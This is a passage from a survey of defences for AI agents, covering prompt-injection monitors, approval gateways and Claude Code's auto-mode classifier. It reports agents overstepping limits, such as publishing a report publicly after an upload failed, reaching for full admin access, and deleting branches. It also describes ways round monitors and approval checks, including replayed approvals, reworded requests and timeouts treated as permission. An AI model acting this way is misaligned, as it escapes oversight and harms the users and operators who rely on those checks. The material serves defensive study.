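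In the live trials, two open models, Qwen and Hermes, worked on the report task with no guard, a short hand-written guard, or Agenra. Each model had 20 runs with fixed attacks under each condition. Without a guard, Qwen sent the raw report in 15 runs and Hermes in one. Neither model sent it with either guard. Qwen completed 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes 10 under all three conditions, although both completed all five tasks without an attack. Agenra prevented the leak without reducing the number of tasks completed, but it did no better than the hand-written guard. Three Claude configurations also worked on GitHub tasks, but no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those runs show no benefit from a guard.

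Agenra's overhead is small: a workflow of three to five calls took between 1.3 and 3 milliseconds, including the time to run the tools, which is up to twice as long as with a Python version of the same monitor. The researchers also wrote the report policy for CaMeL's policy engine, and both versions made the required decision in all 384 test cases. Agenra's main advantage over hand-written code is probably that its quotas and origins are declarations, which software can analyse when somebody changes them.

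### What the proofs assume

The machine-checked proofs cover the origin check, the quotas and the comparison of old and new policies. For policies like the one in the example, they also show that no outgoing email contains data derived from a confidential source unless a trusted function such as Sanitize released it. These guarantees depend on several assumptions about the application.

The policy has to contain the rule that its author intended. The version in the live trials had no origin rule, so it accepted any Public text as the body of the email. When the researchers replayed the calls that the agents had proposed, this version admitted five whose body came from the wrong source. The hand-written guard refused all five. The researchers then added the origin rule, but the policy still needs another rule to restrict what goes into Sanitize. Without one, an agent can pass an attacker's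 text through that function and send the result to Alice.

The labels must also be right. If a developer registers the private report as Public, the monitor will let the agent send it, and every proof will still hold. Sanitize must remove the private fields, because changing a label doesn't change the text.

Finally, every relevant effect has to pass through the monitor. In one test, a batch file-deletion tool deleted more than its declaration listed, and the monitor allowed the undeclared deletion. Monitors that apply stateful rules to system calls try to cover such actions at the operating-system level. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

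### A definition of security against prompt injection

Agenra's proofs establish particular facts about its monitor, but they don't show that an agent as a whole is secure against prompt injection. Showing that would first require a definition of security. The strictest traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant cannot meet this definition if its job includes answering meeting requests with the user's availability.

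Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, offers a more practical definition, with proofs checked by the Isabelle proof assistant. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. Let $D(X)$ be the set of pairs of possible private data that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input to agent $X$ and observing the result. In simplified notation, the real agent is relatively secure if

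$$D(\text{agent}) \subseteq D(\text{reference})$$

If an injected email makes the assistant send the user's calendar, this doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. But if the injection makes the assistant include a password-reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no email could get that code from the reference agent.

The definition can classify a leaky agent as secure. For example, a task might tell anyone whether their guess at a secret number is right. An attacker can already tell any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole number adds no new distinguishable pairs, and the agent still counts as secure. Dongol gives a stronger definition that rejects this case by requiring the reference agent's inputs to be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

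The main theorem concerns a rule much like the blunt one for the sales forecast. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This makes the agent relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the attacker observes only the content and order of messages, and that the points at which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance. Under this rule, an agent can't reply to an email after reading it. A monitor that refuses everything also counts as secure, so completion rates like those for ToolFence matter.

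Dongol also applies the definition to 25 small example agents, several of which resemble parts of the three designs. In one, the agent may send a single email with any contents, so an injected call can use up the quota first and send the reset code. This supports fixing the values as well as the number of uses, as ToolFence does. In another, an attacker who can observe refusals learns a private setting, which is close to the problem ARM targets. In a third, every message passes a check on the data it contains, but private notes determine which of two harmless messages the agent sends, and the attacker learns something from the choice. Labels that track only data don't catch this, so *Agenra* does not claim noninterference.

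None of this shows whether ARM, ToolFence or Agenra is secure. The definition requires a plan that is complete before the agent reads anything untrusted, but these designs also serve agents that choose each call as they go. The main theorem excludes a model that decides when to obey based on the monitor's responses, so it doesn't cover an agent that reacts to a refusal as Chinaei describes. The definition also concerns only leaks, so an agent that paid Mallory $100 without revealing anything private could still count as secure.

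## Suspending an action until a person decides: a Kubernetes reference architecture

The monitors in ARM, ToolFence and *Agenra* can check where a value came from or how often an agent has used a permission, but not whether restarting a payment service tonight is a good idea. A governed interface can leave such a decision to a person by holding the agent's request until someone answers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how this could work for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters.

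The framework assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. Network rules let the agent contact only its model, a name-lookup service and a gateway. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for the cluster, so the agent cannot reach the cluster directly.

### Permissions by action and environment

How much the agent may do alone depends on the type of action and on where it takes effect:

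| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs or settings) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (open a pull request, do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges the pull request |
| Act (change something directly) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refused |

In production, the cluster itself refuses an agent's deletions, so nobody can allow one by approving it at the gateway. Before accepting a change, the cluster's API server evaluates an admission policy, a set of rules about who may change what. The sample policy stops agents from deleting the objects that keep a service running, reducing a service to zero copies, or changing the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes or the agents. It would block these changes even if an agent stole its own account's token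 and managed to reach the API server directly.

The sample rules don't quite match the table. The admission policy refuses these deletions everywhere, including in development, where the table allows them with approval. The gateway's sample policy has no rule for restarts outside production, so it denies them by default, though the table allows them automatically. In both cases the rules are stricter than the table, which is the safer error. More worryingly, the admission policy covers only two kinds of object, so the agent's ordinary permissions have to prevent it from deleting a storage volume.

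### One restart, from alert to log entry

Podala Narasimha follows one production change through the design:

1. An alert reports a high error rate in the checkout service. A planning agent receives the task.
2. A separate reading agent, which has only read-only tools, summarises the recent logs and metrics. The planner receives the summary as quoted data, because an attacker may have written some of the log lines.
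3. The planner proposes a rolling restart of the service. The gateway's policy requires approval for restarts in production, so the gateway suspends the call.
4. The gateway shows an on-call engineer who requested the change, the rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of the difference it would make.
5. The engineer approves. The gateway forwards the call to a tool server with a token limited to this purpose.
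6. The tool server sends the change to the cluster, which checks the account's permissions and the admission policy before accepting it.
7. The logs link every step in one trace, from the alert to the cluster's own audit entry.

The preview is more useful for some changes than for others. When an action cuts a service from five copies to two, the preview shows the reviewer the main consequence. But a restart changes little more than a timestamp in the configuration, so the reviewer has to judge it from the logs and the rationale.

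The rationale probably comes from the agent, and a hijacked agent can write a convincing one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 15 language models as reviewers. In one example, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description, but all 15 refused when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the call itself, with both recipients in the title.

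Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they support building the card from the call and labelling the agent's explanation as untrusted.

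The sample rules have another gap at the sixth step. The admission policy applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster, but the tool server makes the change with an account from a different part, so the policy would not check the restart. It also wouldn't catch a request to reduce checkout to zero copies if the gateway mistakenly let one through. Elsewhere, Podala Narasimha specifies that the admission policies should cover the tool servers' accounts too, so an administrator who copied only the sample would have to widen its policy.

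### What an approval covers

The gateway ties the engineer's approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so changing any argument invalidates the approval, which also expires. Podala Narasimha writes that these limits are meant to prevent the agent from reusing the approval for a different action. However, they alone don't stop the agent from repeating the same action before the deadline, because a second restart of checkout, for example, would have the same hash as the first.

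Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, adds the missing condition. This is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and Das lists pending patent applications on some of the concepts. Under the draft, the component that runs the tool recomputes the hash from the actual call and uses up the permission as it runs it. With this addition, a call $c$ may run only if

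$$H(c) = h_{\text{approved}} \;\wedge\; t < t_{\text{expiry}} \;\wedge\; \text{the approval is unused}$$

In Das's example, the permission lasts nine seconds, starting only after all the checks on the request, including any human approval, have finished. Nine seconds would be far too short for a person to answer, so a system needs one deadline for the reviewer's answer and a much shorter one for using the permission. *Agenra* also has one-use approvals, and an approval counts as used even if the tool then fails. This prevents accidental repeats when the tool did its work but failed to report it, but it also means the system must ask the reviewer again after a real failure.

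Many agent frameworks lack some of these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. In four of the eight, someone who could resume a paused run or alter its stored history could change what ran after approval. Five mechanisms ran an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier copy of the run. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the binding test because it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones. The researchers tested each framework's documented approval feature, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

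A hash doesn't detect changes outside the data it covers. If somebody publishes a new version of checkout under the same tag while the engineer is deciding, the restart may launch software that the engineer never considered. He and Yu's drift check is meant to catch this kind of change.

Asking about every exact call is tedious, so products offer wider approvals. GitLab, which hosts code and supplies coding agents, describes three widths in GitLab's *[DAP] Enable tool approval with wildcard/pattern approvals*:

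| The user approves | Later calls that run without asking |
|---|---|
| This call | None |
| This call for the session | Calls with exactly the same arguments |
| This tool for the session | Calls to the tool with any arguments |

GitLab's reason for the widest option is that a developer running a series of npm commands, which manage and run JavaScript packages, shouldn't have to approve each one. But npm can also publish a package publicly. A later GitLab proposal, *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, would allow npm commands in general but always require approval for a publish command, so somebody has to anticipate each such exception.

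Das objects that consent for a session becomes outdated when the policy, the destination or the chain of delegation changes. Such consent also ignores arguments, so permission to issue a refund of 12.00 would cover one of 1,200.00. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 production systems with runtime approval and finds that most ask for approval of single commands or calls.

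As a compromise, Kodathala and colleagues let reviewers in their own gateway tick "allow similar", which permits further calls with the same tool and recipient, up to a fixed amount, number of uses and expiry time. With a simulated reviewer who reads the main fields but sometimes misses a changed recipient, this option cut one attack's success rate from 20% to 0%, because the changed recipient fell outside the permission. With a simulated reviewer who often approves without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval covered several later calls. The researchers chose both reviewers' error rates, so only the direction of each effect is informative.

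### Who may approve, and what happens when nobody does

In the checkout example, an automated alert started the task, so the engineer is approving an action they didn't request. Podala Narasimha doesn't say whether people may approve their own requests. In GitLab's agents, the user answers the prompt. This catches the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect against a user who wants to cause damage. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties would require a second person, which seems worthwhile for payments and production changes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets each tool's policy specify its approvers.

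The agent must not be able to answer for the reviewer. In many frameworks the approval code runs in the same process as the agent, so malicious code that took over the process could supply the answer. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note for a widely connected personal agent, handles the decision in a gateway. A request can appear on a phone, a web page and a chat app at once, and the first valid answer counts. Anyone might obtain the link to a request, so having the link isn't enough to approve it.

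If nobody answers, the safe result is refusal, or as Das puts it, "Timeout is not ALLOW". OpenClaw's design denies a request if it expires, the run stops, the gateway restarts or the request can't reach any reviewer. But according to the design note, existing settings could turn a timeout into permission, and changing them is left to a later release because users may rely on them. Anyone who configures an approval system should check for such a setting first.

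Refusing after a timeout also has a drawback, because checkout keeps failing if the on-call engineer is asleep. The usual remedy would be to alert a second engineer well before the request expires. A company could also permit restarts without approval for services where an unnecessary restart does little harm.

Under *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a notice that the call is pending and can do other work while it waits. The software saves the call's exact parameters and resumes from that copy after approval. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, the agent writes a short program that searches for an onboarding guide and, if there is none, asks to save one. After approval, the system replays the program using the recorded search result, so if a colleague added a guide during the wait, the approved write would create a second one. Cloudflare includes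 a way to undo the write, which is a good safeguard for a document but wouldn't help with a message that somebody had already read.

### Refused, sent back or held

Products often use words such as "blocked" and "rejected" for three different outcomes, which leave the agent with different choices:

| Outcome | Can this call still run? | What should the agent do? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for good | No | Give up on the action |
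| Refused with an explanation | No | Propose an acceptable alternative |
| Held for a person | Yes, if someone approves | Wait or do other work |

Podala Narasimha's sample rules block outright any request to reduce a production service to zero copies. They also block deletions, but with advice to open a pull request, so the agent can propose removing the service and a person can decide whether to merge the change. Restart requests go to the engineer for a decision.

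GitLab's Reject button sends the agent the same signal whether the reviewer means "never do this" or "use the test database instead", and the agent may then stop or try something else. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent also receives the reviewer's reason, which is more useful to an agent working as intended. But the reason may also help a hijacked agent find a request that will pass, so a short refusal is probably better for the most dangerous actions.

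*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes separate rules for ending and pausing a run in IBM's CUGA agent. One kind of rule ends the run when a user asks for something forbidden, such as deleting every customer contact, and another pauses it before a risky tool call. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past the first rule, but the second holds the resulting database deletion until a person decides. Refusals based on a request's wording are easy to evade, but rewording doesn't affect a rule that checks the call itself. The paper's benchmarks measure task completion, not how often either rule prevents harm.

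### Approval rules in GitLab and Pegasus Studio

GitLab introduced approval rules for its agents' tools in June 2026, as a beta feature. According to GitLab, an agent with access to a project could previously use any of its tools, including destructive ones. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* offers three modes. "Always Allow" is the default for reading. "Always Ask", the default for writing and deleting, shows the user a card with the tool's name and a description of the action. "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent.

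Owners set the rules for a group of projects, and an individual project can make them stricter but not looser. If the service can't determine which rules apply, the agent gets no tools. However, the documentation gives "Always Allow" as the mode for a tool with no rule at any level. That contradicts the defaults for writing and deleting, so it would be safer for an administrator to set a mode explicitly for every tool.

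Coverage is a larger problem. According to GitLab's list of known issues, the modes have no effect on agents in its automated job runners, where the runner's own permissions apply. In August 2026, GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`* described server-side enforcement as off by default for sessions in code editors and on the command line. An owner could therefore set deletion to "Always Deny" without the rule applying to every agent.

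*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps scientists build and run large computations on shared clusters. Its agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to the agent's own configuration could remove the need to ask. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

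This avoids many prompts, since most of a coding agent's writes are edits to the project. But the rules rely on the coding agents' built-in permission systems, and every program in the user's environment holds the user's credentials. The cluster can attribute a job to the right person but can't verify that the person approved it, so it would presumably accept a job from a program that bypassed the prompt.

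In one case, two runs of a black-hole imaging workflow failed because some required software images were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. The evidence comes from cases the developers selected, and the system's users have mostly been they and their collaborators. Thareja and colleagues plan to let the agent take a class of actions without approval only after records show that it rarely needs correction. They had not yet collected any user feedback for that purpose.

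### When repeated failures go to a person

An agent often tries again after a refusal or a failed repair. Podala Narasimha's framework limits this with a circuit breaker, which stops the agent's attempts and hands the incident to a person. The breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. For example, if checkout is failing because of a database fault, an agent without this limit might restart checkout repeatedly and make the outage worse. Such loops can occur without an attacker, and Podala Narasimha considers them the most likely harm in practice.

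The framework gives no thresholds. With a low threshold, people have to handle many problems that the agent could have solved on its next attempt, while a high one allows more damage. An attacker who can plant instructions in the logs might also provoke refusals to take the agent out of service. Stopping the agent is usually better than letting it continue, but a team that depends on it for repairs needs to be able to work without it.

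Limits should apply to pending approvals as well, because an agent can keep asking until a tired reviewer says yes. Kodathala and colleagues found no cap in any of the seven approval mechanisms where they could test for one. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three denials. With these limits, repeated requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated reviewer, compared with 100% without them. The trials did not measure how real people respond to repeated prompts.

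### How far the framework has been tested

Podala Narasimha has not tested the framework on a running cluster. The evaluation consists of a table matching ten kinds of threat to the layers meant to stop them, and four attacks worked through on paper. The table's entries are the author's own assessment, and the evaluation includes no figures for successful attacks, delays or the number of approvals engineers would have to handle.

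The proposed experiments include measuring approvals per incident and turning off the upper layers one at a time to check that the next layer prevents the harm alone. The layer test would be a good place to start. With the gateway's rule against zero copies turned off, the cluster should reject the request, but the sample admission policy, as published, would probably allow it.

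## What people do with approval prompts: Claude Code

Kodathala and colleagues tested their approval gateway on simulated reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides evidence about real ones because it used to ask users before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most plans to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to. The company had found that people approved almost every prompt, and that participants in a paid study caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. The evidence for the change is fairly strong for plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker where the danger depends on what the user meant.

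### Rules first, then the classifier

In Manual mode, the old default, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Users and administrators can adjust this with rules. An allow rule lets matching calls run, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call in every mode.

Auto mode keeps these rules and hands most of the remaining decisions to the classifier. Anthropic documents a fixed order, in which the first step that applies settles the matter. The rules come first. Reads, and edits to files in the project, then run without review. Everything else goes to the classifier, with a few exceptions. For a developer with one rule of each kind, five actions might go as follows:

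| Proposed action | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy cloud infrastructure, which a deny rule covers | The deny rule | Blocked |
| Publish a package, which an ask rule covers | The user | Waits for an answer |
| Run the project's tests, which an allow rule covers | The allow rule | Runs |
| Edit a source file in the project | A built-in exemption | Runs |
| Force-push a branch (overwrite its shared history), which no rule covers | The classifier | Normally blocked |

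In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise, the commands most able to do damage would bypass the classifier. Allow rules also can't approve writes to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, which an agent could change to loosen its own permissions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad call, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A quick first pass answers yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. Only the calls it flags get a second pass, in which the model reasons before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic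 employees, adding the second pass cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

Users can lift many of the classifier's blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to name the dangerous detail. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the branch. Users can also forbid actions this way, such as by telling the agent not to push. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check, so a prohibition can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must always hold.

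A few blocks are meant to apply whatever the user says. Anthropic calls these hard denies, and by default they cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies, but these still depend on the classifier recognising the action. A deny rule in an organisation's managed settings takes effect before the classifier runs, and Anthropic says nothing can override it. By contrast, a developer's own exception can cancel an ordinary classifier block that the organisation added.

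After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the refusal. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause auto mode and bring back manual prompts. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. This is a circuit breaker like Podala Narasimha's, but with specific thresholds. It passes the decision to the user just when the agent has been most persistent, so it works only if the user reads the prompt with some care.

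Unattended runs have no user to ask for approval. In the original design, reaching a threshold ended the process. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action doesn't run but the agent continues. This seems a weaker safeguard, since the agent can keep looking for a way through until the run ends. Claude Code separately handles commands that would delete the home directory or another critical location. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond, and the command is refused if they don't.

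### What users did before the change

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and neither figure proves that people are careless. Anthropic compares the 97% with users' responses to Claude's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that users do read plans, but the two rates measure somewhat different things, because users often reject a plan just to ask for a revision and a single command leaves little to revise.

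The settings users chose are more informative. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. Many users had therefore already removed the human check before auto mode could replace it.

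Developers report the same habits to researchers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that manual approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their diligence in surveys like this. But they do seem to direct their attention sensibly, since 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

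*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, so some reports had both problems. A prompt to run a project's set-up script, for example, shows as little of the command's effect as the prompt for the test run in the auth.ts session. Closer attention wouldn't have helped much there, but a clearer prompt of the kind Kodathala and colleagues propose might have.

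### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving the prompt did not run anything harmful.

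The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes such a decline as a hypothesis for future work, and these results fit it well.

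Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, auto mode and the testers both caught $937 - 800 = 137$ commands, which agrees with $143 - 6 = 137$. Neither caught the remaining $1{,}053 - 137 - 800 - 6 = 110$.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
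| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts show what a person would add. If a command ran only when both the classifier and the tester agreed to it, the two would stop 943 commands:

$$\frac{137 + 800 + 6}{1{,}053} = 89.6\%$$

The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. Having someone answer every prompt in every session would add about half a percentage point. The gain is small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

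A product could instead let the classifier flag commands and have a person make the final decision. In this study, that would have removed most of the protection, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. Only 137 would have stayed blocked, or 13.0% of the total. This estimate assumes that people treat a rare warning like a routine prompt, but they would probably be more careful with a warning.

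### How far the study carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The gap is too large for sampling error or a mild bias to explain, but the test's design may well have made human review look worse than it usually is.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. They also knew that the environment existed only for the study. It can be reasonable to approve more in such an environment, and 82.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent works in a controlled or isolated one. An engineer working in production would surely catch more than 13.6%, though nobody knows how much more.

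The study also measured only one kind of error. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without the rate of mistaken blocks, which Anthropic doesn't give for these sessions. The 0.4% from its employees' traffic suggests that the rate is low. Finally, the testers judged the text of Claude Code's ordinary prompt, so the study compares auto mode with the existing prompts and doesn't show how people would do with better ones.

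An independent experiment from the same month found much better human performance in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The participants fell into three groups:

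| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules, with prompts where a rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even the 59.6% makes the participants look a little worse than they were. Most of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach, though many people would welcome it. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

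Several differences could explain the gap between these results and 13.6%. Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain words, and participants had no other work to do. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous shell command somewhere in a long coding session. People seem able to judge an agent's actions fairly well when they see only a few and understand what each one does, but approval prompts in coding tools rarely meet either condition.

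The second group directly tests flagging actions for a person to decide. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, and the participants then approved 46% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to fully explain such approvals, because the third group saw far fewer prompts than the first and still let more overreach through. Participants in the third group could have blocked a whole category of action in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't purely randomised.

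### Why the miss rates differ

Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Miss rates in other tests of the same feature range from 6% to 81%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, then checked each of the 253 state-changing actions that followed. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

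| Test | What the dangerous actions were | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Tester study, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands in a prompt | 11% |
| Apollo Research, before improvements | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 12% |
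| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the scope of an ambiguous request | 81.0% |

Most of the variation comes from how visible the danger is in the command itself. A command that sends passwords to an unknown server looks wrong whatever the user asked for, so the classifier usually stops it. In each of the 52 real cases, by contrast, the agent was trying to help, and an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Ji and colleagues deliberately left the scope of their requests unclear, so nearly every case depended on this sort of judgement.

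Gaps in coverage also account for some of the 81.0%, because 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The file edits mattered most in clean-up tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents got an equivalent result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can review and undo them with version control, which is reasonable for source code but less so when a file controls something outside the project.

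After Apollo shared its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is decent evidence that the improvement extends beyond the known attacks. Ji and colleagues ran their test before the change, so it is unknown whether it helped with ambiguous requests.

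The classifier relies heavily on what the user has said, so a user's own words can get many actions approved. *Ajar* (2026) tests auto mode by making the agent propose particular calls. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tested. This is mostly the right behavior, since users are entitled to give orders. But auto mode probably gives little protection to someone who pastes in instructions from a stranger, much as ToolFence couldn't help a user who supplied an attacker's account number.

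Results on prompt injection are better, though the classifier may explain only part of this. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its own automatic reviewer.

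The developer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant confirmation, but he points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent testing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before the tests. The command would look like an ordinary step in the user's task. He recommends keeping data and tools that could cause harm out of the agent's reach.

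### Real sessions and three blocked actions

Controlled tests can't show what happens in ordinary work, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level.

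Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects, but the users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they include riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, the rates would differ even with equal amounts of harm. The result supports the view that auto mode isn't making things worse, but it doesn't show that auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

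Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
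- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Nobody had attacked these agents. In the first case, the agent met an obstacle and took another route to the same goal, one that was publicly accessible. A rule about the internal drive would not have covered this route, but the classifier could stop it because it checks where data is going, whichever tool sends it. Companies naturally publish their successes, and these three don't show how often the classifier fails. The danger was real, though. In Anthropic's log from before auto mode, one agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

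### A second judge: Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers a similar check, in preview, for companies' agents. Administrators write rules in ordinary English, and a language model checks each proposed call against those rules and against what the user requested. A call must pass both tests unless administrators turn off the second.

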